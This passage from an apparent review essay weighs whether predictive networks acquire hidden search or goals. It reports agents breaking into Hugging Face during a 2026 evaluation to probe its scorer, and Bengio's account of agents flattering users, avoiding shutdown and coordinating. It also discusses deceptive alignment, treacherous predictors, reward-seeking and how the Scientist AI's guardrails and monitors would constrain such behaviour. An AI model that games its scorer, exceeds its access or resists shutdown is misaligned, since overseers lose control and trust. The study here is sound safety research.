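These objections answer Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument, but not Yudkowsky's original claim about ability. That ability matters if surrounding software carries out the network's predictions, but in that case the goal comes from the user's prompt, not from an approximation error.

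### Only one network survives training

The next argument concerns the training process more than the network:

1. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well but behave differently elsewhere.
2. Some of them may select their outputs for the effects.
3. An exact Bayesian predictor averages over all the settings, so a rare bad one has little influence.
4. Gradient descent returns a single setting.
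5. If that setting is bad, no other setting can outvote it.

Suppose a company uses a predictor to block any action with more than a 1% chance of causing serious harm. One in 1,000 of the predictor's possible parameter settings is treacherous and assigns zero risk to a certain dangerous action, while the rest assign 50%. The exact predictor averages over all the settings, gets 49.95%, and blocks the action. A predictor that uses a single setting drawn at random gives the same forecast on average, but it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing the treacherous setting and allowing the action.

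Examples from Hubinger and colleagues support the first premise. An agent trained in mazes where every door is red may learn to look for doors or for red things, and these aims lead to different behavior only once it meets a blue door. Wrong aims that fit the training data as well as the intended one can greatly outnumber it. Sometimes training cannot select the intended aim even when the data contain enough information to identify it. Suppose pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward arrives when the lamp lights. The timing shows that the reward is for the lamp, but training selects only on behavior, and an agent that values the button presses it just as one that values the lamp does.

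All these examples start with an agent that has an aim. The argument therefore explains why a goal-directed network would go unchecked, but it does not support the second premise, which depends on the other arguments.

Bengio and colleagues propose a network that would represent many explanations, but training still keeps only that one network, so Hubinger's answer to Cohen applies to it too.

A more direct reply is to keep several networks and act only when they agree, as in the imitation method of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, lists five problems with this in *Formal inner alignment prospectus*. The mildest is the computation needed to train many networks. If each training run had an independent 10% chance of producing a safe network, it would take 44 runs to be 99% sure of having at least one.

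But like Hubinger, Demski expects separate runs to fail together. The method also works only if there is a good hypothesis that no bad hypothesis ever out-predicts, even by luck. Cohen had argued that an imitator can be larger than the person it imitates, but Demski estimates that finding an exact copy of his own brain would mean considering at least 10^100 hypotheses, even if he had only 100 neurons with ten settings each.

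He considers the fourth problem decisive. A bad hypothesis can force the system to ask for help at any moment, and the request itself could do the damage, for example if a self-driving car stopped to ask during an emergency manoeuvre. Lastly, nobody can say how long it will take to expose all the bad hypotheses. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains why, using the example of a program that has printed only ones so far. The program might be running a hidden calculation and print something else when that finishes. To be certain that a program of length L is trustworthy, one would have to watch it for longer than the longest finite calculation that any program of that length can perform. That time grows too fast with L for any computer to calculate it in general.

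### A penalty on running time

If searching takes time, training could penalise slow networks. *Embedded Agency* raises this idea on the grounds that a mesa-optimizer needs time to think, and Hubinger and colleagues expect such a penalty to make search rarer, because training would do more of the work in advance and store the results as heuristics. But they call it a double-edged sword:

1. Searching for what training really rewards can take a lot of computation.
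2. A proxy that usually goes along with it is often much cheaper to check.
3. A time penalty therefore favours proxies in whatever networks still search.
4. A search for a proxy can go wrong when the proxy and the reward come apart.

Suppose one candidate answer in 50 is good, and a search has time for 1,000 operations. If checking a candidate against the full objective takes 100 operations, the search can check ten candidates and finds a good one 18% of the time. If checking a candidate against a proxy takes 10 operations, the search can check 100. Even if one in ten of the answers it chooses is bad, it succeeds about 78% of the time.

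Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selects for the spread of genes but gave humans a direct dislike of pain. A child who cared only about spreading genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later. In another of their examples, a cleaning robot learns to maximise the dust in its bag and eventually vacuums up the soil from a plant pot.

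When a network is trained to predict text, its proxy for accuracy usually concerns the text itself. The network cannot check its guess against the next word while it is working, so any search it runs has to use a substitute, such as how well a continuation fits the writer's style. That substitute can give wrong forecasts for unusual writers, but it does not rank forecasts by what readers will do. Log loss on fixed text, unlike evolution or robot training, does not reward outputs for their effects. The argument from limited computation therefore gives a good reason to expect unreliable searches, but only a weak one to expect searches aimed at the outside world.

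Researchers have asked whether a strict enough limit on computation rules out such searches. Their test case is a minimal circuit, the one with the fewest logic gates that solves a given problem. Hubinger and colleagues speculatively conjectured that a minimal circuit cannot be a mesa-optimizer. The maze example makes this doubtful. A circuit that labels the cells of a six-by-six grid takes a few thousand gates, while a table that treats every layout separately takes billions. As Demski notes, much of AI consists of ways to avoid calculations of exponential size, so a limit on gates rules out the table long before it rules out a clever algorithm.

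In the 2018 post *Open question*, Christiano asked whether a minimal circuit could contain a "daemon", an older name for an unwanted optimizer. He explained that this is hard to rule out, even though it seems that deleting the daemon would always leave a smaller circuit that still solves the problem. If the daemon is obfuscated, so that its parts are tangled up with the useful ones, no efficient procedure can turn the circuit into a smaller one that works. A proof would have to show that a smaller circuit exists without giving an efficient way to find it.

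Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) argues that if the smallest circuit that solves some task uses search, one can construct a task whose minimal circuit deceives its users. Critics doubt the assumption because search may not need the least computation for the tasks and architectures in use today.

Another counterexample uses a circuit that predicts an opponent's moves in a series of games. The opponent knows that we train the circuit only on the early games, and plays those games as a different kind of player would. The minimal circuit for the early games contains a model of that invented player, so the circuit's forecasts mislead us in the later games. The harmful aim comes from the opponent who produced the data. Neither example shows that the preference for small circuits creates harmful aims, so they are stronger evidence that a time limit can't guarantee against such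 aims than that it isn't useful.

A penalty can also combine length and time, as the speed prior does. Demski considers making the time penalty steeper, so that memorising an answer incurs a smaller penalty than any calculation that takes more than, say, quadratic time. But he argues that this would not exclude human-like intelligence, because a human brain uses about the same amount of processing for each new response, so its total processing grows only in proportion to the number of responses. He also argues that a treacherous calculation could proceed a little at a time over the months in which the system has to run anyway.

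Some of Hubinger's later work is pessimistic about time penalties. According to *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of a talk he gave, a deceptive network (one that behaves well in training only to protect an aim of its own) uses more computation than an honestly aligned one. It also says that a bias against computation strong enough to prevent deception would leave developers with an uncompetitive product. The summary calls these claims somewhat speculative.

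### Does training remove computation that doesn't help?

One reply to all four arguments is that gradient descent gradually removes anything that makes predictions worse. If part of a network sometimes sacrifices accuracy to influence a reader, the loss rises and the next update weakens that part. A skilled schemer could avoid this by behaving well throughout training, but training would first have to produce less skilled schemers, which would sometimes misjudge whether they were in training.

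Cohen and Hutter think that even a part of a network that schemed skillfully would not last. Suppose one part imitates people accurately, and another part, with its own goal, controls whether the imitation is output. In training, the second part always has to let the imitation through, so a constant could replace it, and its weights would be more useful for something else, such as spotting exceptions. They compare this with a network trained to identify both the subjects of pictures and the artists of recordings. If training continues on pictures alone, the network gets worse at identifying artists as its weights adapt to pictures.

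They also doubt that the schemer would know it had anything to protect. It would need to believe that it persists across updates and that its choices affect them, but it can do its job within a single computation without either belief.

Cohen and Hutter say their argument is not conclusive, because the two parts might share weights. The strength of the pressure is also uncertain. The gradient depends only on the network's behavior on training inputs, so it doesn't directly correct a part that has no effect on the outputs for those inputs. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. At 0.003% per step, an unused weight loses 95% of its size in 100,000 steps, but the gradient keeps restoring a weight that also helps with prediction.

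A related reply is that a network with limited computation has no capacity to spare for unrelated plans. Bengio and colleagues argue that theories requiring more inference than the data or the training domain calls for will be "greatly disadvantaged". Suppose that a hidden plan takes up 1% of a network and that losing this capacity raises the average loss by 0.001 nats per word. This increase is small, but it affects every word, and it is 200,000 times the penalty in the earlier example, where a network was badly wrong on one input in a billion.

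This reply is good against a plan that needs its own machinery, but much weaker against one that can reuse what the network already has. Demski points out that if the data describe people who pursue goals, a good predictor already has to represent goals and planning, so a harmful variant may need few extra parts. Real networks also often have spare capacity. Researchers can often delete a large share of a trained network's weights with little effect on its accuracy.

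Bengio and colleagues (2026) give an argument that doesn't depend on where the harmful outputs come from. A predictor can sustain a harmful influence only if its errors fit together across many questions, and they argue that such patterns are rare among predictors with a given loss. If steering a project required 100 errors in particular directions, the probability that independent random errors would all go in those directions is about 10^−30. But a single search for the harmful outcome would produce all 100 errors, so they would not be independent. The argument is therefore strongest against accidental errors, and extending it to such a search requires a further reason to think that training rarely finds one.

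### When an argument for danger fails

Demski has a different objection to this whole exchange. He sees the arguments of Hubinger and colleagues as illustrations of a core problem, which is that a large space of possible networks contains some malign ones, training keeps only networks that score very well, and some malign ones score very well. Unless someone can rule out this overlap or show that it is tiny, training might return a malign network. Demski complains that people treat the arguments as the problem itself and feel safe once they have found a gap in each. Some conclude, for instance, that a network trained only to predict cannot have the problem.

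He is right about the burden of proof, since showing that the maze solver has no goal of its own does not show that the next network has none. But his reasoning applies equally to a network that predicts perfectly in training and then prints only pictures of paperclips, which hardly anyone expects to see. It shows that a malign network is possible, but not how often gradient descent would find one, which the four arguments were meant to address.

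The two networks also differ in how much harm they could do unnoticed. Users would within minutes switch off the one that prints paperclips. The malign one could answer just one question in a million wrongly, choose the question where an error does the most damage, and still have an excellent average loss.

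## Have search or goals been found inside trained networks?

Theoretical arguments can't show how often training produces a network that searches, or one that selects its outputs for their effects. Researchers have therefore looked inside trained networks, mainly with probes and interventions, and the best studies use both. A probe is a small model trained to read information, such as a future chess move, from a network's activations (the numbers its layers compute for a given input). In an intervention, researchers change some of those activations and record how the output changes.

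These studies give good evidence that some networks optimise a prediction as they run and that others plan ahead. There is much less evidence that any network trained only to predict has a goal of its own.

### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

Suppose a prompt contains two examples, in which the input 1 goes with the output 2 and the input 2 with the output 4, and asks for the output when the input is 3. One way to answer is to fit the rule y = w × x by gradient descent, starting from w = 0. Each step is

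new w = w + (η/N) × the sum of (y − w × x) × x over the N examples

where η is the step size. With η = 0.2, the first step gives w = 1 and a prediction of 3. The second gives w = 1.5 and a prediction of 4.5, and further steps approach the right answer, 6.

A transformer's attention layer can produce the same predictions without storing w. It multiplies each example's input by the new input to get a score, here 3 and 6. It then multiplies each example's output by its score and adds the results: 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. Multiplying this sum by η/N, which is 0.1, gives 3, the prediction after one step. The layer also replaces each example's output with the remaining error, here 1 and 2. A second layer repeats the calculation with these errors and adds 1.5 to the prediction, bringing it to 4.5.

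Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved the general version of this equivalence in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Their construction omits softmax, the step in which standard attention turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. They then trained a single attention layer without softmax on a continuous stream of new problems, each with ten examples of a hidden linear rule, to test whether training would produce the construction.

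The trained layer's predictions were almost the same as those of one gradient step with the best step size. After a simple rescaling, averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones left the loss unchanged. On inputs larger than any in training, the layer and the gradient step got worse by the same amount. Networks with more layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, but closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for the curvature of the loss.

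In that experiment, the training data consisted entirely of regression problems. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, by von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), moved closer to language modelling by training transformers to predict the next item in a sequence. In the simplest case, a hidden matrix, new for each sequence, turned every item into the next. The paper's hypothesis is that the network fits its own matrix, Φ, to the sequence so far by reducing

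the sum of ½ × (next item − Φ × item)² over all earlier steps

The evidence fits this account well. The first layer combined each item with the one before it, which produces the pairs needed for the fit. Probes recovered the next item from the activations more accurately in later layers and in longer sequences. As sequences grew, the errors of three-layer and seven-layer transformers fell almost exactly like those of the proposed method run for three and seven steps. The researchers had tuned those steps to predict well, not to match the transformers.

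Von Oswald and colleagues call the learned process a mesa-optimizer. The name is reasonable, although the process adjusts a single candidate to reduce the loss rather than generating several and selecting among them. It never needs to compute the loss itself. Its objective is also no cause for alarm, because it depends only on the sequence so far. When the noise and prior are both Gaussian, the best fit with a suitable penalty on large values gives the exact Bayesian forecast, so each step reduces the approximation error.

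It is much less clear whether language models learn from examples in this way. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that nobody trains language models on long lists of regression problems. They also point out that, at the scale of LLaMA, the construction requires more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, while real models have far fewer zeros. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because only certain products of the matrices matter, and matrices with far fewer zeros can have the same product.

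Shen and colleagues' best argument is that a gradient step using all the examples at once gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA-7B's predictions changed when they rearranged eight examples in its prompt. This rules out an exact equivalence between learning from a prompt and taking such a step, but not an approximate one. They conclude that the question is open.

Even for linear regression, researchers disagree about which algorithm transformers use to reduce their prediction error. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Such a method can square the remaining error at each step, going from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.0001, while plain gradient descent removes only a fixed fraction of it.

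### Look-ahead in a chess network

Planning is closer to the safety worry, because a planner chooses actions for their later consequences. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an external search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the external search. It has 109 million weights in 15 layers and outputs a probability for every legal move in a single forward pass. Even without external search, its Lichess rating is above 2,600.

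In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should compute something about h4 before it settles on g6. The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model does for each token, so the researchers could test this directly. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not. For each, they found a slightly altered position that changed the network's preferred move, then copied activations from that position into the network as it processed the original. In other tests, they set the attention between particular squares to zero.

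| What the researchers changed | Fall in the log odds of the right move |
|---|---|
| Square where the third move lands (h4 in the example), layer 10 | 1.88 on average |
| Whichever of 61 other squares mattered most, layer 10 | 0.55 on average |
| One attention value linking the third move's square to the first's | More than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles |
| Attention that traces where the piece could go after the third move | At least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles |

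A fall of 1.88 takes a probability of 50% down to 13%. In the third row, the researchers removed just one of the about 1.5 million attention values that the network computes for each position. A probe also predicted the third move correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, which would make the look-ahead a search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves and can process information up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

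The network learned by predicting, under log loss, how often an external search had visited each move, not by playing for a reward. Like the maze predictor, it ranks its options the way the system it imitates does, in this case a search designed to win.

But the network's look-ahead does not always determine its output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would have output at each layer if the later layers had contributed nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the move was correct at a middle layer but wrong at the final output. Look-ahead still worked normally in these positions. The solutions were mostly sacrifices, and in 68% of cases the network replaced them with a quiet move. In 97% of cases, the network rated the correct move higher in its estimate of who would win. When the researchers pushed the activations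 away from concepts associated with safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

The network's mistakes here are approximation errors, because the search it imitates would have put almost all its weight on the right move. They lean towards safe play in thousands of positions. The likely cause is a habit that is right in most positions, rather than a goal of keeping games quiet. Approximation errors can therefore lean consistently in one direction without serving any goal.

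### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, with rewards for success. The network had no built-in search or model of what its moves would do.

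The researchers used probes to look for concepts that a plan would need, and found plans forming in the activations. Their interventions confirmed that these plans affect what the network does. The plans appeared in training at the same time as the network became able to play better when given more time to compute before moving. The network's planning method resembles a search that runs forwards and backwards at once.

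Later in 2025, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues described such a network's mechanism in more detail. Parts of its memory store the direction in which it will push a box from each square. Its weights extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path runs into an obstacle, the network erases the path's last few steps so that another path can take over.

This is the clearest example of a learned planner that chooses actions for their effects. The experiment shows that gradient descent can find a planner when planning increases reward, so the existence of learned search is hard to dispute. But trial-and-error training rewarded the network for exactly the effects it plans for, so the result does not show that a network trained to predict would acquire such a goal.

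### Rhymes chosen in advance

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. The model was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote the second line, features (patterns of activity that stand for a concept) for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active. *how a llm thinks*, an overview of the research, explains that the model then writes the line to fit the word. The line ended in "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", and in "green" when they inserted "green".

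*What's the plan?* (2026) calls this study qualitative and proposes simpler measurements that work on many models. In these tests too, steering the activations could change the model's later choice of rhyme or its answer to a question. The paper also cites an older finding that models nudged towards a wrong answer often write reasoning that supports it, and treats this as a sign that they represent the answer before they explain it. This is weaker evidence, because the suggested answer is already in the prompt and could influence each word directly.

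An exact Bayesian predictor would also have to consider the rhyme early. Suppose the poet has "rabbit" in mind with probability 0.6 and "habit" with probability 0.4, and would open the line with "His hunger" with probability 0.5 if the rhyme is "rabbit" and 0.1 if it is "habit". That opening then has probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34, and computing this requires considering both rhymes. A model generates text by sampling from such predictions, so it uses the poet's probable plan as its own.

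The finding therefore shows that next-word predictors can prepare for words well ahead of the current one. The plan extends only to the end of the line, and the experiments give no evidence that the model chooses "rabbit" for its effect on a reader. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also received further training after learning to predict text, so we can't tell from the original study which stage produced the planning.

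### Characters and the network that predicts them

A goal that matters for safety would have to last longer than one couplet. Language models express lasting aims, but these may belong to a character the model is predicting rather than to the model itself. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a language model first learns to simulate the many people and fictional characters in its training text, and that later training, called post-training, refines one character, the helpful Assistant that users talk to.

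On this account, post-training works partly like Bayesian updating about what kind of character the Assistant is. Other researchers had found that a model trained to write insecure code also expressed a desire to harm people. For example, a model might initially assign a 95% probability to a careful Assistant, who would write insecure code unprompted 1% of the time, and 5% to a malicious one, who would do so 50% of the time. After one insecure answer, the probability of the malicious character rises to 72%. If the user had explicitly asked for insecure code, both characters might have written it, and the probability would have stayed near 5%. Adding such a request to the training prompts does prevent the wider misbehaviour.

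An exact Bayesian predictor with the same prior would make the same inference, so this kind of bad behaviour can appear without any approximation error.

The text a model generates about its aims is poor evidence of them for the same reason. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model generated a continuation in which the goal was making paperclips. They think it very unlikely that training rewarded this. Paperclips are the standard example in stories about dangerous AI, so they are a likely continuation whatever the network's own aims, if it has any.

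Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether there is anything behind the characters a network plays. At one end is the "masked shoggoth", named after a fictional monster, in which the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant only because that serves them. At the other end, the network is like an operating system that runs the characters and has no goals. In between, post-training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters.

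Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, no character lies, but the system still misleads the user. A model rewarded for keeping users engaged could likewise learn to switch to whichever character engages them most. The switching mechanism would then select outputs for their effect, even if it were very simple and none of the characters had engagement as a goal.

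The most informative experiment used a coin toss. The prompt assigned one task to heads and another to tails, described the user tossing a coin, and ended just before the result. In one version, heads meant an easy probability problem and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The lean towards the preferred task held across 50 versions, which covered five tasks the model likes, five it dislikes, and both ways of assigning them to heads and tails.

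This closely resembles the pattern that worries safety researchers. The correct forecast for a fair coin is 50%, but the model's forecasts favour a particular outcome, whichever side of the coin it is assigned to. Before post-training, the same network's forecasts typically stayed near 50%, so in this case the lean came from post-training rather than from learning to predict text.

Marks and colleagues give several possible explanations. The network itself may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, it may predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into text written in other voices. They also note that, outside the usual chat format, post-trained models mostly continue text much as they did before post-training. Given a request for a poem about cats without that format, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the request as part of a computer file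 and completed the file. This counts against the idea that a hidden agent is always active.

The coin test is limited evidence that a pure predictor has no such preferences. It tested only for the Assistant's likes and dislikes, so a predictor with some other aim would also have given 50%. Fifty prompts would also almost certainly miss a subsystem that acts on one question in a million. Marks and colleagues explicitly leave aside the view that a network might pursue its own ends before any post-training, which they regard as extreme. The arguments about limited computation were meant to address that possibility.

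### The incidents of 2026

The misbehaviour of deployed agents in 2026 suggests, but does not prove, that trained networks contain search or goals. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

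In a post of September 2026, Bengio, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, offers one explanation of such incidents. Developers first train a model to imitate human text, most of it written by people pursuing goals, so the model picks up those patterns. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it earns a reward, in three forms:

1. The model learns to reason in a private chain of thought, with rewards for correct answers to problems that developers can check.
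2. It learns to complete tasks by using software and dealing with people.
3. It learns to produce answers that human raters, or AI systems trained to predict those raters, approve of.

After training, the system behaves as if it were still being rewarded. In effect, it searches for actions likely to achieve its goals, and larger models trained for longer search better. The system flatters people because raters often prefer agreeable answers to true ones. Avoiding shutdown and gaining control are useful for almost any goal, and both are common themes in human writing. Cooperation is also useful when several agents have overlapping goals.

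Bengio presents these as hypotheses and says that words such as "seek" are shorthand for how the systems behave, not claims about consciousness. His account fits the Hugging Face case, since training that rewards high scores would encourage a model to attend to the scorer. He favours a different way of training AI, so he is not a neutral judge of the current one. Still, his explanation does not rely on errors in approximating Bayes' rule.

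The incidents have at least four possible causes, and only one of them would disappear if inference were exact:

| Possible cause | Would exact inference remove it? |
|---|---|
| The training text describes people pursuing goals | No, an exact predictor would reproduce them |
| Training rewarded scores or approval | No, the rewards would still favour the same behaviour |
| Software turned the model's outputs into actions | No |
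| Limited computation produced a subsystem with its own goal | Yes, unless the prior itself favoured one |

A report of an agent breaking out of a test environment is compatible with every row. Such cases are strong evidence that current training can produce harmful goal-directed behaviour, but they provide very little evidence about whether a network trained only to predict would do the same because it ran short of computation.

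### What a test would have to hold fixed

A test of that question would have to vary the amount of computation while holding the other causes constant. All the networks would learn from the same data under log loss alone, with no rewards for results and no software acting on their outputs. The data would come from a small artificial world where the exact answers are known. That world would include agents who plan, so that the networks learn planning they could reuse.

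Suppose such a world contains drug companies, paid writers and patients, and a network forecasts whether drug A works. The researchers suspect that some networks' forecasts are skewed towards getting more patients to take drug A. They compare 1,000 forecasts with the exact answers. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, about 500 forecasts would be too high, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 600 would be very unlikely by chance.

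But the chess network's bias towards safe play would pass this test too, so the researchers need a second step. They give the network two versions of the text, one saying that a clinic prescribes drug A if the forecast is high and the other saying that it does so if the forecast is low. The clinic's rule doesn't affect whether the drug works, so the exact forecast is the same in both. A general bias towards optimism about drugs would raise the network's forecasts in both versions, whereas a subsystem with the goal of getting patients to take drug A would raise them in the first and lower them in the second. The coin-toss experiment swapped heads and tails for the same reason.

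If limited computation causes this pattern, networks with more computation should show less of it. The researchers would also have to train many networks from different random starting weights. If one training run in 1,000 produced such a subsystem, they would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is feasible with networks as small as the ones that learned to track hidden states, but not with a leading language model.

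## Can training be arranged so that approximation errors serve no goal?

Any predictor trained with limited computation will make errors. A designer worried about hidden goals can still try to keep training from pushing those errors towards a particular outcome. The most developed attempt is the Scientist AI from LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) described a version of the Scientist AI in which one part proposed theories to explain the data and another answered questions by averaging over those theories. They suggested training it with methods such as generative flow networks, and expected agentic theories to get less prior weight because they are longer. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a newer version with a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator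 (also called the predictor), which only outputs probabilities. The design can tolerate misleading or even self-serving arguments from the generator, because they have no effect unless the estimator approves them. Safety therefore depends mainly on the estimator.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which LawZero announced in July 2026 in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, followed with a formal safety argument. Training starts from a network with random weights, which is too disorganised to pursue any goal, and moves towards the exact posterior, which reflects no preference about outcomes. Bengio and colleagues mainly try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor between these two points.

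### Separating claims from facts

The Scientist AI trains on two kinds of records. Factual records contain what people have measured, computed or proved. Any other text becomes a record of who said what, where and when. For example, "the drug lowers blood pressure" might become "a 2019 article stated that the drug lowers blood pressure", which is true even if the drug does nothing. For each claim X recorded this way, training adds "X is true" as an unobserved variable, and the predictor has to estimate its probability.

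Suppose a drug has a 60% prior probability of working, and the manufacturer would have paid for favourable articles if it didn't. Forty favourable articles are then about equally likely whether or not the drug works, so the probability stays at 60%. Now suppose a hospital adds its own measurements, which are 20 times more likely if the drug doesn't work. The odds that it works fall from 3:2 to 3:40, a probability of 7%. Fornasiere and colleagues make a similar point about an internet flooded with the words "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim, while the Scientist AI should mostly learn about the people who make it.

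The same separation is meant to stop the network from absorbing human goals. Ordinary training rewards a network for continuing a persuasive text persuasively. In the Scientist AI's data, the author's wish to persuade is instead one of the facts that explain the text.

The weak point is that the data don't directly fix the meaning of "X is true" in the network. It could come to mean "careful authors state X", which would explain most of the records almost as well. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn the intended meaning because a single fact can explain measurements, translations and claims by many authors. They treat this as an assumption to test, for instance with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they are about the fact or the claim. The hardest cases to test would be those where all careful authors make the same mistake.

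### Training that ignores consequences

The central rule, consequence-invariant training, is that the loss, the weight updates and the choice between saved versions of the network must not depend on what happens when people use its forecasts. The network can still learn about consequences, for example that closing a certain road delays ambulances. But training must not reward or penalise it because one of its forecasts led someone to close the road.

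Developers could break the rule even with good intentions. For example, if they released two versions of a predictor and kept the one that led to fewer accidents, they would be selecting it for its effects. They may add the accident reports to the data for a later training run, but only as further facts to explain.

Ordinary next-word training on a fixed corpus already satisfies much of this rule. Reinforcement learning from users' approval breaks it.

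Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version. If someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow, swapping heads and tails in every possible future changes neither the past nor any prior probability. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same under every such swap, so it must give heads a probability of 50%. The exact posterior is always consequence-invariant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not in the coin-toss experiment, where its answers leaned towards the task it preferred.

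A second example shows why accuracy alone is not enough. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a right step equals the published forecast of a right step, as long as that forecast is between 25% and 75%. A predictor could steer the marker to 5 by forecasting a 75% chance of a right step whenever the marker is below 5 and a 25% chance whenever it is above. Every forecast would be correct, so the log loss would not reveal the steering.

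Swapping left and right reveals steering towards +5. A consequence-invariant predictor that pushes the marker right at +2 must push it left equally hard at −2 and give 50% at 0, whereas steering towards +5 requires pushing right at all three positions. The test does not exclude steering towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged.

Few real harms have such a mirror image. For example, no swap exchanges "people keep control of AI" with "people lose control of AI" while leaving everything else equally probable. Bengio and colleagues call the dependence on available symmetries a critical caveat, but they don't analyse it.

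The rule applies to the training process, not to every network it produces, because a half-trained network will make lopsided errors. If the starting weights are also unbiased, the rule ensures only that training is as likely to produce a network that steers to +5 as one that steers to −5. Training can produce a network that steers to a particular outcome at most about one time in a million if that outcome has a million equally probable alternatives, but up to half the time if it has only one. Consequence-invariance therefore makes symmetrical goals equally likely, but doesn't show that the network will have no goal.

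### Forecasts that make themselves true

The marker's forecasts come true because someone publishes them, as a forecast of a bank failure might. Suppose that if the published probability of failure is below 30%, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 5%. If it is 30% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 99%. A published forecast of either 5% or 99% would then be accurate.

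A system scored on the accuracy of its published forecasts would do better by forecasting 99% than 5%. Its average log loss would be 0.06 nats instead of 0.20, because the near-certain failure is easier to predict. Training on those scores would therefore teach the system to publish the 99% forecast and cause the bank run.

The Scientist AI is trained only on hypothetical questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the published figure were 40%. The actual effects of publishing never feed back into the same training run. When someone wants a forecast, separate software called the scaffold looks for a figure that would still be right after publication. If it finds more than one, it chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the figure with less predicted harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the forecast that commits least about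 the future, and in the bank example both rules select 5%.

Sometimes no published forecast can match the resulting risk. For example, the risk might be 80% unless a forecast of 50% or more prompts a rescue that cuts it to 10%. The scaffold can then publish the figure with the smallest mismatch, or publish nothing.

This puts the choice in code that people can read. But the hypothetical answers have to be right, and Fornasiere and colleagues say ensuring this is still an open problem. There is no record of what depositors would have done after a forecast that nobody published. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts do change the outcome and adding the results to the training data. Nobody knows yet how well a network would generalise from those situations to a real bank.

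### The guardrail

The predictor is also stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one question to the next, so it is harder for it to carry out a plan over many answers. However, a fixed tendency in the weights can still affect every answer, and the context supplied with a question may include the history of earlier questions.

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate the probability p of a specified harm with and without the answer's release. It compares the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), in the two cases and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise them by a threshold α or more. With α = 1, the scaffold would release an answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, because the log odds rise by only 0.69.

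Ten such releases in a row would raise the probability from 0.1% to about 50%. Bengio and colleagues therefore must also assume that the answers released under the exact posterior's guidance add no more than a separate limit, A_safe, in total. They say developers must check or assume this for each harm and each use. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which would be false for Demski's self-driving car in an emergency.

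The first planned use is monitoring other companies' AI agents. In an April 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio argued that a predictor without goals is enough for this job, because blocking a bad action only requires forecasting its harm.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it with its guardrail raises the log odds of the specified harm by more than A_safe, compared with never giving an answer. The exact posterior supplies the probabilities for this comparison. They group predictors into narrow bands by training loss, and their main result, Theorem 5.26, states that at every step of training

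probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

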